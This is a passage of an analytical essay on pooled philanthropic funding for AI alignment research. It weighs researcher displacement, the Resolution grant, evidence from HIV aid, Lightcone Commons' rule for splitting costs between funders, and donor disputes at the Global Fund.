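In an earlier version of the paper, Myers estimated that moving a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, a change the abstract calls "qualitatively small", takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces that abstract. The published abstract omits the figure and states only that a small change requires a substantial amount of money. One million dollars is about £750,000, so the extra funding for one scientist for one year would be larger than the Alignment Project's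 average grant.

I would not apply that price directly to alignment. Medical scientists have laboratories, equipment and staff suited to one line of work, while a mathematician who takes up alignment theory gives up much less. Many NIH applicants could also get funding for their existing work, so they needed a strong reason to switch. A theorist with no other grant might switch for much less money.

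Targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost. Myers reached this conclusion by estimating how productive the grants were, using applications to the same NIH institute, reviewed by the same panel in the same year, to work out what would have happened otherwise.

A pool can attract researchers from other fields for less money by describing its problems in terms those fields already use. Many alignment problems can be described this way. For example, one approach to supervising powerful AI systems has two of them argue opposing sides in front of a judge. Whether the honest side wins is partly a question in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve, so a complexity theorist could work on it without changing direction much.

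The closer a call's topic is to a theorist's existing work, the more likely it is that the theorist would have done something similar anyway and the pool is only a new source of money for it. Few theorists apply when a call requires a big change in direction, but if it requires almost none, the money may go to relabelled work. The best evidence on a particular grant is the applicant's record. If the applicant's last five papers address the same question as the proposal, the grant has probably changed little about their research.

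### Many applicants, few founders

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field can turn into good work in a given period. Judged only by the number of applications, AI safety has plenty of it. The Alignment Project made 60 grants from a much larger pool of applicants. Evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after a first filter, and at least one evaluator would have supported far more work than the round could pay for. EA Funds says the new Transformative AI Fund could make good use of several times its $1 million starting grant.

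Counts like these overstate the spare capacity because one team can apply to several funds, and some applicants are already doing the work and want someone else to pay for it. Grantmakers are less optimistic. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote when it was still called Open Philanthropy that staff had tried to find out what they were missing. They were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready to start.

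EA Funds thinks the field is short of organisations. There are many fellowships and courses for people who want to enter the field, but much less help for anyone who wants to start a group that could employ them. The Transformative AI Fund therefore aims to increase absorptive capacity, mostly with grants below $150,000. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that more people would try to found something if early money were quick and reliable. EA Funds is raising money for this fund, so it has an interest in saying both that capacity is short and that small grants can increase it. The argument still seems right to me, because a fellowship does little for a researcher who has a good proposal but nowhere to work.

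These accounts are consistent if many people could do useful work under an experienced leader but few could lead. The value of p then depends on what the grant pays for. A grant that lets an existing group hire two postdocs draws on the long queue of candidates and probably has a low p. A grant to set up a new institute requires hiring a director, who may have to come from another group.

Evaluators are also scarce. Favaloro said that a shortage of grantmaking staff, partly due to difficulty hiring suitable people, had held back Coefficient's technical safety grants for a year or two. In 2025, the team had three people investigating more than $140 million of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects evaluators to commit 30 hours, or nine minutes per application for 200 applications. Conscientious evaluators work several times that many hours and still run out of time.

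In the formula, overworked evaluators lower g, the gain from better allocation. If g falls from 0.1 to −0.1 because evaluators don't have time to read properly, and the other invented values stay the same, £1 million adds about £273,000 of research instead of £387,000. A donor may therefore do more good by paying for another evaluator than by giving the existing ones more money to allocate.

Estimating how much of the new money goes to higher pay instead of more research would take a few years of data on salaries, vacancies and staff numbers across the field, which nobody seems to publish. Pooled funds could start collecting these data with little extra work, because every application already includes a budget that lists salaries. If the pay requested for the same job rises much faster than pay for similar jobs outside safety, the share going to higher pay is large. If vacancies fill quickly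 at steady pay, it is small.

Until then, a p between 0.15 and 0.35 seems reasonable for most grants by a safety pool. The top of that range assumes that 70% of the money goes on pay and that a 1% pay rise brings in 1% more people. The bottom assumes that the same rise brings in just under 4% more. With this range and the other invented values, a £1 million contribution adds between £314,000 and £411,000. A grant that pays for well-known senior researchers could have a p well above 0.35.

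### The Resolution grant

The largest recent test of the field's capacity was a $160 million grant from a single donor, Coefficient Giving, to the nonprofit Resolution. Resolution began in June 2026 under the name Sequent and announced the grant in July. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

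Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant in two parts. The base is $108 million, about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The other $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution. Three of its seven founders came from UK AISI and four from Timaeus, the group whose small early grants came up in the discussion of crowding in. More researchers from both organizations followed. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, so the founding teams will probably be a minority by then.

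How much of this is new work depends partly on whether newcomers to the field replace the people who moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Resolution reaches 60 staff, made up of 10 from Timaeus, 10 from UK AISI, 20 from other safety groups and 20 from outside the field. If nobody fills the jobs they left, the field gains 20 people. If UK AISI and the other groups fill all 30 of their vacancies with newcomers, it gains 50. Timaeus's jobs no longer exist because it merged into Resolution. Timaeus would probably have hired some people without the merger, so both figures are a little too high.

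In its launch announcement, Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found organisations is already one of the obstacles to spending money on alignment, and that it may add to the shortage by recruiting the same people. It doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and it accepts that this may reduce their opportunities. It also pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Smaller groups may have to raise pay to keep staff, as the computer manufacturers did when the Pentagon was hiring.

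Moving researchers can still be useful. Resolution argues that separate groups working on different parts of alignment might exchange ideas only every six months, which would leave time for very few exchanges before superintelligence, which it thinks could be only a few years away. Its founders want theorists of how neural networks learn to work daily with people who design ways to supervise them, since each group has part of what the other needs. One large organisation can also afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their newest models. If this is right, the 20 people from UK AISI and Timaeus will produce more at Resolution than they did before, and the gain belongs in g. Resolution only began in June 2026, so it is too early to check.

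Resolution also expects to spend heavily on AI systems that do part of the research, and thinks most of its impact will come from that spending. The supply of this labour is elastic, since anyone with money can buy more of it. If AI systems can take over much of the work, p falls. But Resolution says that AI systems don't yet match the best human researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. More automation would then make people with that judgment more valuable, and their pay could rise faster than before.

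The condition on the $52 million is sensible because it keeps Coefficient from paying for staff that Resolution can't find. But a hire from another safety group adds less to the field than a hire from outside it, and the announcement doesn't distinguish between them. Some of the base is for grants to researchers elsewhere, which could partly make up for hires taken from other groups, but the announcement describes that budget as small.

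The team that moved from UK AISI had run the Alignment Project, which has had no second round. Neither UK AISI nor Resolution links the move to the lack of a second round, so the two may be unconnected.

### What HIV money did to other health work

In global health, funding for HIV grew much faster than funding for other causes for years, and researchers have closely studied what happened to those other causes. HIV money for Uganda and Ethiopia in 2003 and 2004 exceeded their governments' entire annual health budgets, according to *'Show me the money'*, an analysis of American health aid from 1995 to 2019. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV and $18 million for malaria when malaria was its leading cause of illness and death.

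In interviews for *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations*, a provincial official in the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that HIV was taking over from other priorities, and a representative of a donor agency in Ghana called the amount of HIV money "disastrous". These interviews are evidence about where planners' attention went, but they don't show that other programmes would have had more money without the HIV funding.

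In early work on the money itself, Jeremy Shiffman compared how donors' commitments to HIV, other infectious diseases, population programmes and health systems changed over time. According to Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, he concluded that HIV may have caused funding for health systems and population programmes to stagnate, but may have helped some other causes. *'Show me the money'* later found the same pattern in American aid. HIV money rose alongside total health aid, which suggests that the HIV money was additional, but the shares for health systems and reproductive health fell.

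A fall in a cause's share of funding is weak evidence of displacement. If HIV aid rises from 20 to 60 and all other health aid rises from 80 to 90, the share of other aid drops from 80% to 60% even though it grew. Lordan and colleagues therefore measured dollars. They studied 44 countries with a serious burden of HIV, malaria and tuberculosis between 1991 and 2007, and tested whether a country that received more HIV aid than usual received less aid for other diseases in the same year or the next.

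In countries where HIV aid rose by 1%, aid for the general health sector fell by 0.09%. There was no detectable effect on tuberculosis aid, perhaps because donors fund HIV and tuberculosis together, since HIV makes people much more likely to develop active tuberculosis. Lordan and colleagues reported that 1% more HIV aid led to an 11% fall in malaria aid the following year, an effect they called "large and worrying".

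That last figure can't be right as a general rule. It implies that if a country's HIV aid doubled, its malaria aid would fall by more than 99.9% a year later. The problem is probably in the statistical model, which has to separate several closely related measures of HIV aid in a small group of countries. All the displacement effects also disappeared in places where HIV was rare. I would treat the small effect on general health aid as plausible and ignore the size of the malaria effect.

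A clinic can lose its nurses without losing any of its budget, so looking only at money can miss displacement. Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery…*, looked at how HIV aid affected other health services in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010. In some countries it reduced childhood immunisation, especially where there were fewest health workers per person. It may also have improved some services for pregnant women, such as blood tests, which a clinic can offer alongside HIV tests. The immunisation result is the most useful of the HIV findings for a safety pool, because p would also be highest where qualified people are scarcest.

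Donald Shepard and colleagues compared Rwandan health centres with and without AIDS services. They found that adding these services did not clearly divert effort from most other care or clearly improve it, although centres with AIDS services did better at preventive care, including childhood vaccination (reported in Medical Xpress, 2012).

The largest and most favourable study is *Assessing PEPFAR's Impact*, by the American health policy organisation KFF with Brandeis University. It compared 90 countries that received American HIV aid through PEPFAR with 67 that received little or none. KFF found no sign of crowding out. Between 2004 and 2018, child mortality in the PEPFAR countries was 35% lower than the comparison would predict, and maternal mortality was 25% lower. Childhood vaccination rates were 8% to 11% higher, depending on the vaccine.

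A 35% fall is a lot for a programme that doesn't directly pay for general maternal and child care, especially when HIV caused only about 5% of child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2003. So I suspect that PEPFAR countries were also improving faster for other reasons, a possibility KFF raises. The results changed in the one version of the analysis that accounted for other donors' spending each year, though KFF thinks that measure may be mixed up with PEPFAR's own effects. The review *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes* cites a study that found a smaller, negative effect, with PEPFAR slowing the fall in newborn deaths by 0.6%. That study attributed such side effects partly to health workers moving into the donor-funded programmes.

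Together, the HIV studies suggest that a fast-growing cause can help related causes when it pays for things they share, such as laboratories and trained staff, and can hurt them when it hires from a small pool of workers. An alignment fund should therefore do less damage to related research if it pays for shared computing or new doctoral students than if it hires senior people away from that research.

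### Topics and public attention

One shared fund could also narrow what researchers work on. If ten donors choose grants separately and each has a 10% chance of funding an unusual project, the chance that at least one funds it is about 65%. That falls to 10% if a single board with the same odds decides for all of them. Real donors talk to each other and share advisers, so the true gap is smaller.

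Nobody seems to have studied whether funding calls have changed what AI safety researchers work on. Myers's results suggest that a call won't get many established scientists to change topics, since they mostly apply when the topic is already close to their own. But a call can still narrow a field by affecting who stays in it. If a pool funded ten groups that test AI models and none that do theory, few of the theorists would switch to testing, and some would go back to mathematics departments.

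Younger researchers are easier to redirect because they have less to abandon, and the American Economic Association's summary emphasizes that redirecting people becomes expensive once their careers are under way. A pool that pays for doctoral students therefore has a lot of influence over what the field studies ten years later. The Transformative AI Fund tries to limit this influence by accepting applications for any idea, and it expects a good share of its best grants to fund ideas it would never have thought to request.

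Resolution similarly argues that AI companies' safety research has narrowed to too few lines of work, nearly all experimental. It attributes this to the pull of urgent problems inside a company, so a wider range of donors wouldn't necessarily fix it. A pool can help by deliberately funding work the companies neglect.

Critics of AI safety often say that talk of a future AI catastrophe distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them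 more in the first place.

This is good evidence against the charge as it applies to the public, at least over the few minutes after reading a headline. It provides very little evidence about research, because people can become more afraid of one thing without becoming less afraid of another, but researchers have a limited number of working hours. A researcher who spends an afternoon on deceptive AI systems can't spend it on biased hiring software. To find out whether safety money takes researchers away from present harms, someone would have to follow the same people over several years and see what they stopped publishing on after they got a safety grant.

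## What donors gain by pooling, and what it costs

Even a fully displaced contribution adds research if g, the gain from better allocation, exceeds the pool's fees. Hard problems do need more money and expertise than one funder has, which is the usual argument for pooling, as in Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Collaborative Giving*. But that argument gives no estimate of g. The table lists six possible gains, with an invented example of each.

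| Possible gain | Invented example | g |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer applications and reports | A team's paperwork falls from 8% to 4% of its working time | 4.3% |
| Shared vetting | 60% of the pool's grants pay for good research, against 50% of the donor's own | 20% |
| Larger or longer grants | Staff lose two months to job worries every three years instead of every year | 13.3% |
| Bargaining power | A 20% discount on computing, which takes 30% of the grant | 6.4% |
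| Spread risk | The donor would have backed the same kinds of project alone | 0% |
| Access for donors with no staff | 60% of the pool's grants pay for good research, against 40% of the donor's own | 50% |

Spreading risk does not by itself raise g, because g is an average. Suppose each alignment project independently has a 10% chance of an important result. A foundation that funds two projects alone has a 19% chance of at least one such result, while a pool that funds 60 is almost certain to get one. But a pound buys the same expected number of important results either way. Spreading risk raises g only if lone donors avoid risky projects that are worth more on average.

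The last row is the largest because g measures the pool against whatever the donor would otherwise have chosen. An entrepreneur who would have asked a friend for advice may gain a lot from a pool's vetting, while a foundation with good technical staff may gain almost nothing.

### Paperwork and vetting

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a fellowship that pays one year of a researcher's salary and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they spend 300 days applying for about 230 working days of research. For a real example, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme received 654 applications and made 42 grants, or about 16 applications per grant. If each application took a day, applicants would have spent about 16 working days per grant, which is tolerable for a grant that funds a year of work but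 wasteful for one that funds a month.

A shared application saves time if it replaces several others. In Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and give some logistical details. Funders and evaluators on the platform can all read the answers. The platform also imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, so some people have applied without filling in anything new.

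Pooling doesn't by itself simplify the paperwork. In a recorded conversation with Chen, Habryka complained that applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had to answer questions in three forms, copy material into a separate document, and explain why they needed money quickly even if they didn't. Habryka was planning a rival platform at the time and had reason to be critical, but Chen, who had applied himself, called the process the most complicated he had seen.

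Easy applications also move work from applicants to evaluators. Astral Codex Ten turned down some good ideas because nobody could examine them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them. Ten funders who each spend five hours on the same proposal use 50 hours, while one specialist could learn more in 20. SFF expects evaluators to at least skim every application in the round, whereas Lightcone Commons lets them stay within their own subjects.

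Foreign aid shows how easily the savings can fail to appear. In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors and recipient governments promised to use common procedures and cut duplicate reporting. Wood, Betts and colleagues (2011), in *The Evaluation of the Paris Declaration*, found the results disappointing compared with early hopes of quickly reducing the burden of managing aid. Judging by the dispute over sector-wide approaches, one reason may be that some donors changed their procedures slowly or not at all. A ministry dealing with those donors has to write the new joint report as well as the old separate ones.

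The same could happen in an alignment pool whose sponsors keep their own scoring and grant agreements. A donor that wants the 4.3% in the table should check that joining the pool means dropping its own forms.

### Buying in bulk

Global health researchers have measured the gain from bargaining power better than the other gains from pooling. Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2021), in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*, used sales data on 40 important drugs in seven countries to compare prices under different purchasing systems. Central purchasing by the public sector led to lower prices. The reduction was smaller where fewer companies supplied the drug, since a large buyer has less bargaining power when it can't buy elsewhere.

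This evidence is about governments pooling their purchases rather than donors pooling their gifts, but Gavi pools both. In October, Gavi and UNICEF agreed a price cut of about 40% for a malaria vaccine, so the same money buys about 67% more doses. Some of that gain might have come anyway as the manufacturer's costs fell, so bargaining could have added at most about 67%.

Pools can buy little of what research needs in this way. Most of an alignment grant pays salaries, and a pool that used its size to hold salaries down would lose researchers to AI companies. Computing power is the exception, but a few firms sell most of it, so the finding about concentrated suppliers is discouraging. If a pool got only 5% off computing, and computing took 30% of its grants, g would be about 1.5%, not the 6.4% in the table.

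Some companies give computing away instead, usually on their own product. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on its Tinker service for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. The credits help only researchers who need that service. A small funder can also share facilities. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants with office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and applicants can ask for any one of the three.

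An alignment pool may do better to bargain for access to models that companies haven't released. A single university group can't buy that access at any price, and a company might find it easier to vet one pool's grantees than to answer 60 separate requests. None of the main pools has published terms like these, so this gain is still only possible.

A large pool can also make grants that no single member would, and it can test teams before committing to them. The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which combines $17.25 million of American public money with money from the technology industry, gives eight teams $250,000 each for six months and then has them compete for $10 million over several years. Bak-Coleman dislikes this approach and compares it to a startup accelerator. Spending $2 million to decide who gets $10 million is expensive unless the six months also produce useful research.

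### How Lightcone Commons splits a bill

When several donors want to fund the same project, they need a rule for who pays what. Business investors want to be first because early money buys the largest stake, as Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* points out. Charity has no such reward to prevent funder chicken, in which each donor holds back in the hope that others will pay.

The platform's answer comes from SFF's S-process, where the S stands for simulation. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes a procedure that goes roughly like this:

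1. Each evaluator writes down the order in which they would spend money if they were the only funder. They might fund project Alpha until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar for Beta, then fund both until Gamma is as good, and so on.
2. Each funder makes a similar list of evaluators, projects or both. A funder can give Alice's recommendations the first $500,000, say, and then divide the rest between Alice and Bob.
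3. Software works through all the lists. Where several people want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets for the round.
4. Each funder sees which grants would result and decides how much to put in, which can be nothing. If one funder changes its amount, the others can change theirs.
5. When everyone has approved the result, the funders have two months to pay. The platform bars anyone who doesn't.

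The lists have to include well more projects than the available money could fund. An evaluator who expects to direct $1 million may find that other funders are sharing the cost of the first few projects, which leaves money for projects further down the list.

In a small round with two funders, A has a budget of $200,000 and would give a certain project up to $100,000. B has a budget of $100,000 and would give the same project up to $150,000. Both rank the project first. They both want to fund its first $100,000, so they split that amount in proportion to their budgets, with A paying $66,700 and B paying $33,300. Only B wants to fund the next $50,000, so B pays all of it. The project gets $150,000, and A has $133,300 left for other things and B has $16,700.

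Both funders do better together than alone. A spent two-thirds of the $100,000 it was ready to spend. On its own, B could have given the project at most $100,000, which is $50,000 less than B wanted it to have.

### A funder that hides its interest

If A leaves the project off its list, B still wants to give the project as much as $150,000 but has only $100,000, so B's whole budget goes to it. A saves $66,700, B pays $16,700 more than before, and the project gets $50,000 less.

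A has lost nothing by its own standards, because it wanted the project to have $100,000 and the project has that much. Only B cared about the missing $50,000, which makes the temptation stronger than it first looks.

A can also shade its interest without dropping the project entirely:

| Most that A says it would give | A pays | B pays | Project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (the truth) | $66,700 | $83,300 | $150,000 |
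| $75,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| $50,000 | $33,300 | $100,000 | $133,300 |
| Nothing | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

In the second row the project doesn't lose a dollar. A saves $16,700, and whatever came second on B's list goes without.

In the conversation with Chen, Habryka replies that funders decide last. Evaluators may well be tempted to rank a project low because they expect someone else to recommend it, but funders read the evaluators' reasoning before committing any money and can send their money elsewhere. By default, every evaluator and funder on the platform can also see each evaluator's list, so someone who praises a project all year and then leaves it off their list will have to explain why.

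This works against evaluators who leave out an obvious favourite, because they take part in many rounds and depend on funders' trust, and the omission is easy to spot. It works less well against small adjustments, because a limit of $75,000 looks the same as the honest view of someone slightly less keen. In the example, the person hiding something is the funder, who moves last and whom only the organisers can remove from the round. The other funders can respond by cutting their own amounts, but if B does that to punish A, the project loses money.

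Another weakness of the rule is that a funder can lower its share without dishonesty, because shares depend on the money it brings to the round, not on its wealth. If A brings $100,000 and spends its other $100,000 privately, the budgets are equal and each funder pays half of the first $100,000. A's bill falls from $66,700 to $50,000, the same saving as in the second row of the table.

These problems are probably small for now, because the first round had few large funders, who know one another and expect to meet again. Lightcone Commons calls the rule imperfect but good enough, which seems right as long as the group stays small. If dozens of newly rich donors join and each gives once, reputation will do less to prevent these problems.

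### Early grants that the next round repays

Funders may also wait because they decide at different times. If A pays a project's salaries in September and the other funders decide in December, A may have covered a cost that they would have shared.

Lightcone Commons deals with this through "direct grantors", people who get a budget from a funder to make grants immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates money to that project, the first $10,000 of that allocation goes back into the grantor's budget instead of to the project.

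In the example, suppose A has set aside a separate pot for early grants, and its grantor gives the project $30,000 in September. Without repayment, the December round would only have to bring the project from $30,000 up to $150,000. A and B would split the next $70,000 two to one, and B would pay the last $50,000. A would pay $76,700 in all, $10,000 more than if it had waited, and B would pay $73,300. With repayment, the round would allocate the full $150,000 as if the early grant had not been made, return $30,000 to A's pot and send the project the other $120,000, so A's share would stay at $66,700.

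This removes the penalty for going first, which is one cause of funder chicken, and leaves the grantor with only the risk that the round's funders don't want the project. If rounds repay 80% of early grants in full and the rest not at all, a grantor who starts with $100,000 can make about $500,000 of early grants before the money runs out. Habryka also encourages funders to repay part of the cost of projects that narrowly missed the cut.

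Repayment doesn't remove the incentive to hide interest, since A can still understate its interest when the round comes. Repayment also works only if the other funders rank the project as though it had no early grant. If they move it down their lists because it already has $30,000, the grantor doesn't get repaid.

SFF has a larger version, called speculation grants. According to Manifund, about 40 people hold budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, about $20 million in total, up from $4 million when the programme began. A speculation grant also guarantees a project a place in the main round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had one, so a quick grant meant for urgent cases has become close to an entry requirement. Lightcone Commons has dropped the link between quick grants and entry to the main round.

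Organisations can rely on early money that isn't certain. Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked speculation grants to advocacy groups in the 2026 round after telling about 25 organisations to expect the money, and guessed that between $3 million and $10 million was held up. If a pool's early grants can stop without warning, a careful nonprofit will keep applying elsewhere and lose the saving in paperwork.

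### Fees, hours and delay

Lightcone Commons charges 3% for the platform, and evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. Both come on top of the grants, so a donor who wants $1 million to reach projects pays $1.05 million. The fees are about 4.8% of that total, and a fully displaced contribution breaks even at a g of 5%. Donors who move large sums pay less. The platform's 3% applies even to money that donors send themselves.

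The time a donor saves depends on how it takes part. Habryka suggests two to three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about ten for one who has to work out which evaluators to trust, and about 50 for one who wants to choose projects directly. A donor giving $100,000 who works out which evaluators to trust, instead of choosing projects directly, pays $2,000 in evaluator fees to save about 40 hours, or $50 an hour. That is cheap for someone who can give away $100,000, provided the evaluators choose at least as well as the donor would.

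The more important benefit may be that a donor doesn't have to trust anyone with the money in advance. A new foundation has to hire staff before it knows whether their judgment is good, and Habryka thinks this is why so many rich people hand their giving to relatives or old friends. On the platform, a donor can read the evaluations, see exactly which grants another $1 million would pay for, and leave if unconvinced. If that brings in people who would otherwise have put off giving for years, it lowers d as well as raising g.

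Evaluators do much of the work, and Habryka asks each for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 in each round. Fifteen evaluators at those minimums would put in 900 to 1,200 hours on the first round. With about $45 million to give away, they would spend one hour on every $37,500 to $50,000. Coefficient Giving's three technical grantmakers in 2025 had about one hour for every $27,000, if each worked 1,700 hours on the $140 million they were investigating. Many Lightcone evaluators will exceed the minimum, so the gap may be smaller, but there's no sign here that pooling leads to closer scrutiny of each dollar.

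Evaluators' pay also rises with the money that funders direct through them. At the full 2% rate, they would earn $900,000 on $45 million, an average of $60,000 each. This is a decent reward for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for having opinions that rich donors already like. A fixed fee for each application read would avoid that, but evaluators would then earn as much for bad recommendations as for good ones.

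Delay is the drawback that applicants notice most. SFF closed its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, admitted that it had caused "delays in grant decisions" as well as confusion and a backlash from some evaluators. For the first Lightcone round, applications closed on 23 August and recommendations were due around 23 October. Funders then have two months to pay, so some of the money might not arrive until late December.

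Lightcone Commons says that an ordinary charitable grant application takes more than six months, so four months would still be an improvement. Habryka hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. The platform could do this without waiting for every funder's annual board meeting, but everyone involved would have to review applications faster.

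At the Treasury's discount rate, a four-month delay to a £1 million project costs only about £11,000. That figure doesn't include the effect on a small group that can't pay its staff in the meantime. If one of its three researchers takes another job after two months, the project may no longer be worth funding when the money arrives.

### What the first round can show

By 1 November, the platform's site listed the first round at about $45 million, according to Manifund, well above the sum expected at launch. By then, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets had announced a $275,000 grant from the round. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided all the grants and published a report on what it funded.

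The growth shows that funders want the service. It is much weaker evidence about g, because a list of grants can't show what the same funders would have supported separately, and the projects have had only weeks to produce anything. Some of the money, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's balance, would have gone to safety projects anyway.

### Mistakes that funders make together

Donors who use the same evaluators can all be wrong at once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed its S-process with this danger in mind. According to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process is meant to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Committees that vote tend to favour the widely acceptable projects.

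SFF also uses a "mean recommender", an artificial evaluator that averages the judgments of the real ones. Funders can send money through it as they would through a real evaluator. If one of twelve evaluators gives an unusual project 12 points and the other eleven give it none, its average is 1, so it loses to a conventional project that all twelve rate at 2. With real evaluators, the enthusiast's money would have gone to the unusual project. SFF attributes $10.4 million of its 2026 main round, about a sixth of the total, to the mean recommender. Averaging reduces the effect of one person's bad judgment, so it is a reasonable choice for part of a budget, but the larger that part becomes, the more the process resembles the committee it was supposed to replace.

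Some shared errors start before the evaluators see the applications. On Lightcone Commons, staff first give every application several ratings of one to five stars. An evaluator with 30 hours and hundreds of applications will probably start with the high ratings, so a project that the staff underrate may never be read by any evaluator. The platform could easily test this by hiding the ratings from a few evaluators each round and seeing whether their lists differ.

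Evaluators also read and debate one another's reasoning. This helps when one of them knows something the others don't, such as a fraud at an applicant's earlier employer, but it also lets a confident, mistaken argument persuade everyone. A pool can get both shared information and independent judgments if evaluators submit a first list before they see anyone else's. Funders can then see what changed after the discussion.

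Pooling also does not protect a fund against the AI crash that Chen asks about if most of its donors hold AI shares. A government department or a foundation with ordinary investments would add more protection than another donor with AI shares, even if it gave less.

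## Who controls the money when donors disagree

Donors who pool their money will sometimes disagree about who should get it, and some will want to stop paying. What happens then depends on rules that donors may not have read closely when they joined. A foundation about to put £1 million into a pool should ask:

- Who votes on grants, and does a bigger contribution buy more votes?
- Who can stop a grant that the voters want to make?
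- Can a donor leave, and does its unspent money leave too?
- Who may apply, and who can change that rule?
- Who gets the balance if the organisation that runs the fund closes?

The Global Fund's board has 20 voting members with one vote each, according to its bylaws (Global Fund, 2022). Ten represent donor governments, companies and private foundations, and ten represent poorer countries, nonprofits and people affected by the diseases the fund fights. A motion needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each group, so four members of either group can block it when everyone attends.

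The board can also pass motions by default. A grant then goes through unless four members of one group object, but a refusal to make a grant stands unless four members of each group object. This makes blocking spending easier than forcing it. The World Bank holds the money in trust, and if the fund closes, its assets go back to the donors to spend on similar work.

The United States has one vote at the Global Fund, or 5% of the total, according to *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance*. For 2011 to 2013 it announced $4 billion, when the fund expected to pay out about $10 billion, according to HIV Treatment Bulletin's *Analysis of why the Global Fund cancelled Round 11* (2011). A donor that large has influence beyond its vote because it can stop paying.

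People who work with these funds describe them in much the same way. In *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives*, Witter, Palmer and colleagues (2025) drew on interviews, meetings and a survey with about 335 participants in 66 countries. They concluded that funders hold the most power because only they have the "ultimate sanction" of withdrawing their money. Board members serve short terms and meet about twice a year for a few hours, so senior staff have a lot of influence. Several participants said that representatives of poorer countries could not speak freely at board meetings. These are perceptions, and the researchers recruited some participants through referrals, but three disputes over health money fit the account well.

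### Fraud at the Global Fund in 2011

In December 2010 the Global Fund's inspector general reported fraud and irregularities in grants to four countries. Sweden held back the €167 million ($226 million) it had planned to give for 2011 to 2013, according to KFF. In late January 2011, days after news stories about the fraud, Germany stopped its €200 million ($270 million) payment for the year.

Investigators had found losses of $34 million, which the fund put at 0.3% of the $13 billion it had paid out since 2002. Germany was withholding about eight times as much as the fund was known to have lost. But the investigators had examined only a tiny fraction of the grants, so 0.3% was a minimum. The Associated Press (2011) reported that they had found losses of up to 67% in Mauritania.

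By August, Germany, Sweden, Denmark and the European Commission were holding back more than $500 million of the Global Fund's budget of about $3 billion, according to KFF's *Lancet Reports On Global Fund Donors That Have Held Back Contributions*. The fund's staff insisted that no planned work had suffered. On 22 November, the board cancelled Round 11, a round of new grants it had opened in August, after many countries had already put a great deal of work into their proposals.

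Round 11 was cancelled mainly because of a more cautious method of forecasting income, not because of the frozen payments, according to an analysis in the newsletter *Global Fund Observer* that the HIV Treatment Bulletin reprinted. About two weeks earlier, the same newsletter had published Rivers (2011), *Board Cancels Round 11 and Introduces Tough New Rules for Grant Renewals*, which blamed donors who had changed their minds about pledges or delayed paying them. Only Denmark had formally cut its pledge, by about $10 million. Italy, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands owed about $535 million from earlier years, but the board had known that in May, when it let the round go ahead. Germany paid all of its €200 million for 2011, though the second half came a day after the cancellation, as Devex reported.

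The later explanation is more convincing because it accounts for what changed between May and November. The freeze may still have made the forecasters more cautious, but the analysis attributes their caution to the economy and politics.

The lower forecast led the fund to cancel Round 11 because a rule put renewals of existing grants ahead of new ones. In May the fund expected to pay out about $11 billion over three years. By November it expected to pay out about $10 billion, which was about 9% less but still 25% more than in the previous three years. Over the same months, the estimate of what would be left for Round 11 fell from $1.55 billion to minus $0.6 billion.

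The board also ended renewals for upper-middle-income G20 members unless they had an extreme burden of disease. China had been expecting about $880 million in renewals and lost more than any other country.

The donors did get reforms. According to the article *The Global Fund*, an independent panel made six recommendations, including a new strategy for managing risk and a new process for approving grants, and the fund reorganised itself. So a fund sometimes fixes a real problem only because donors threaten to leave.

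### Vaccine policy at Gavi

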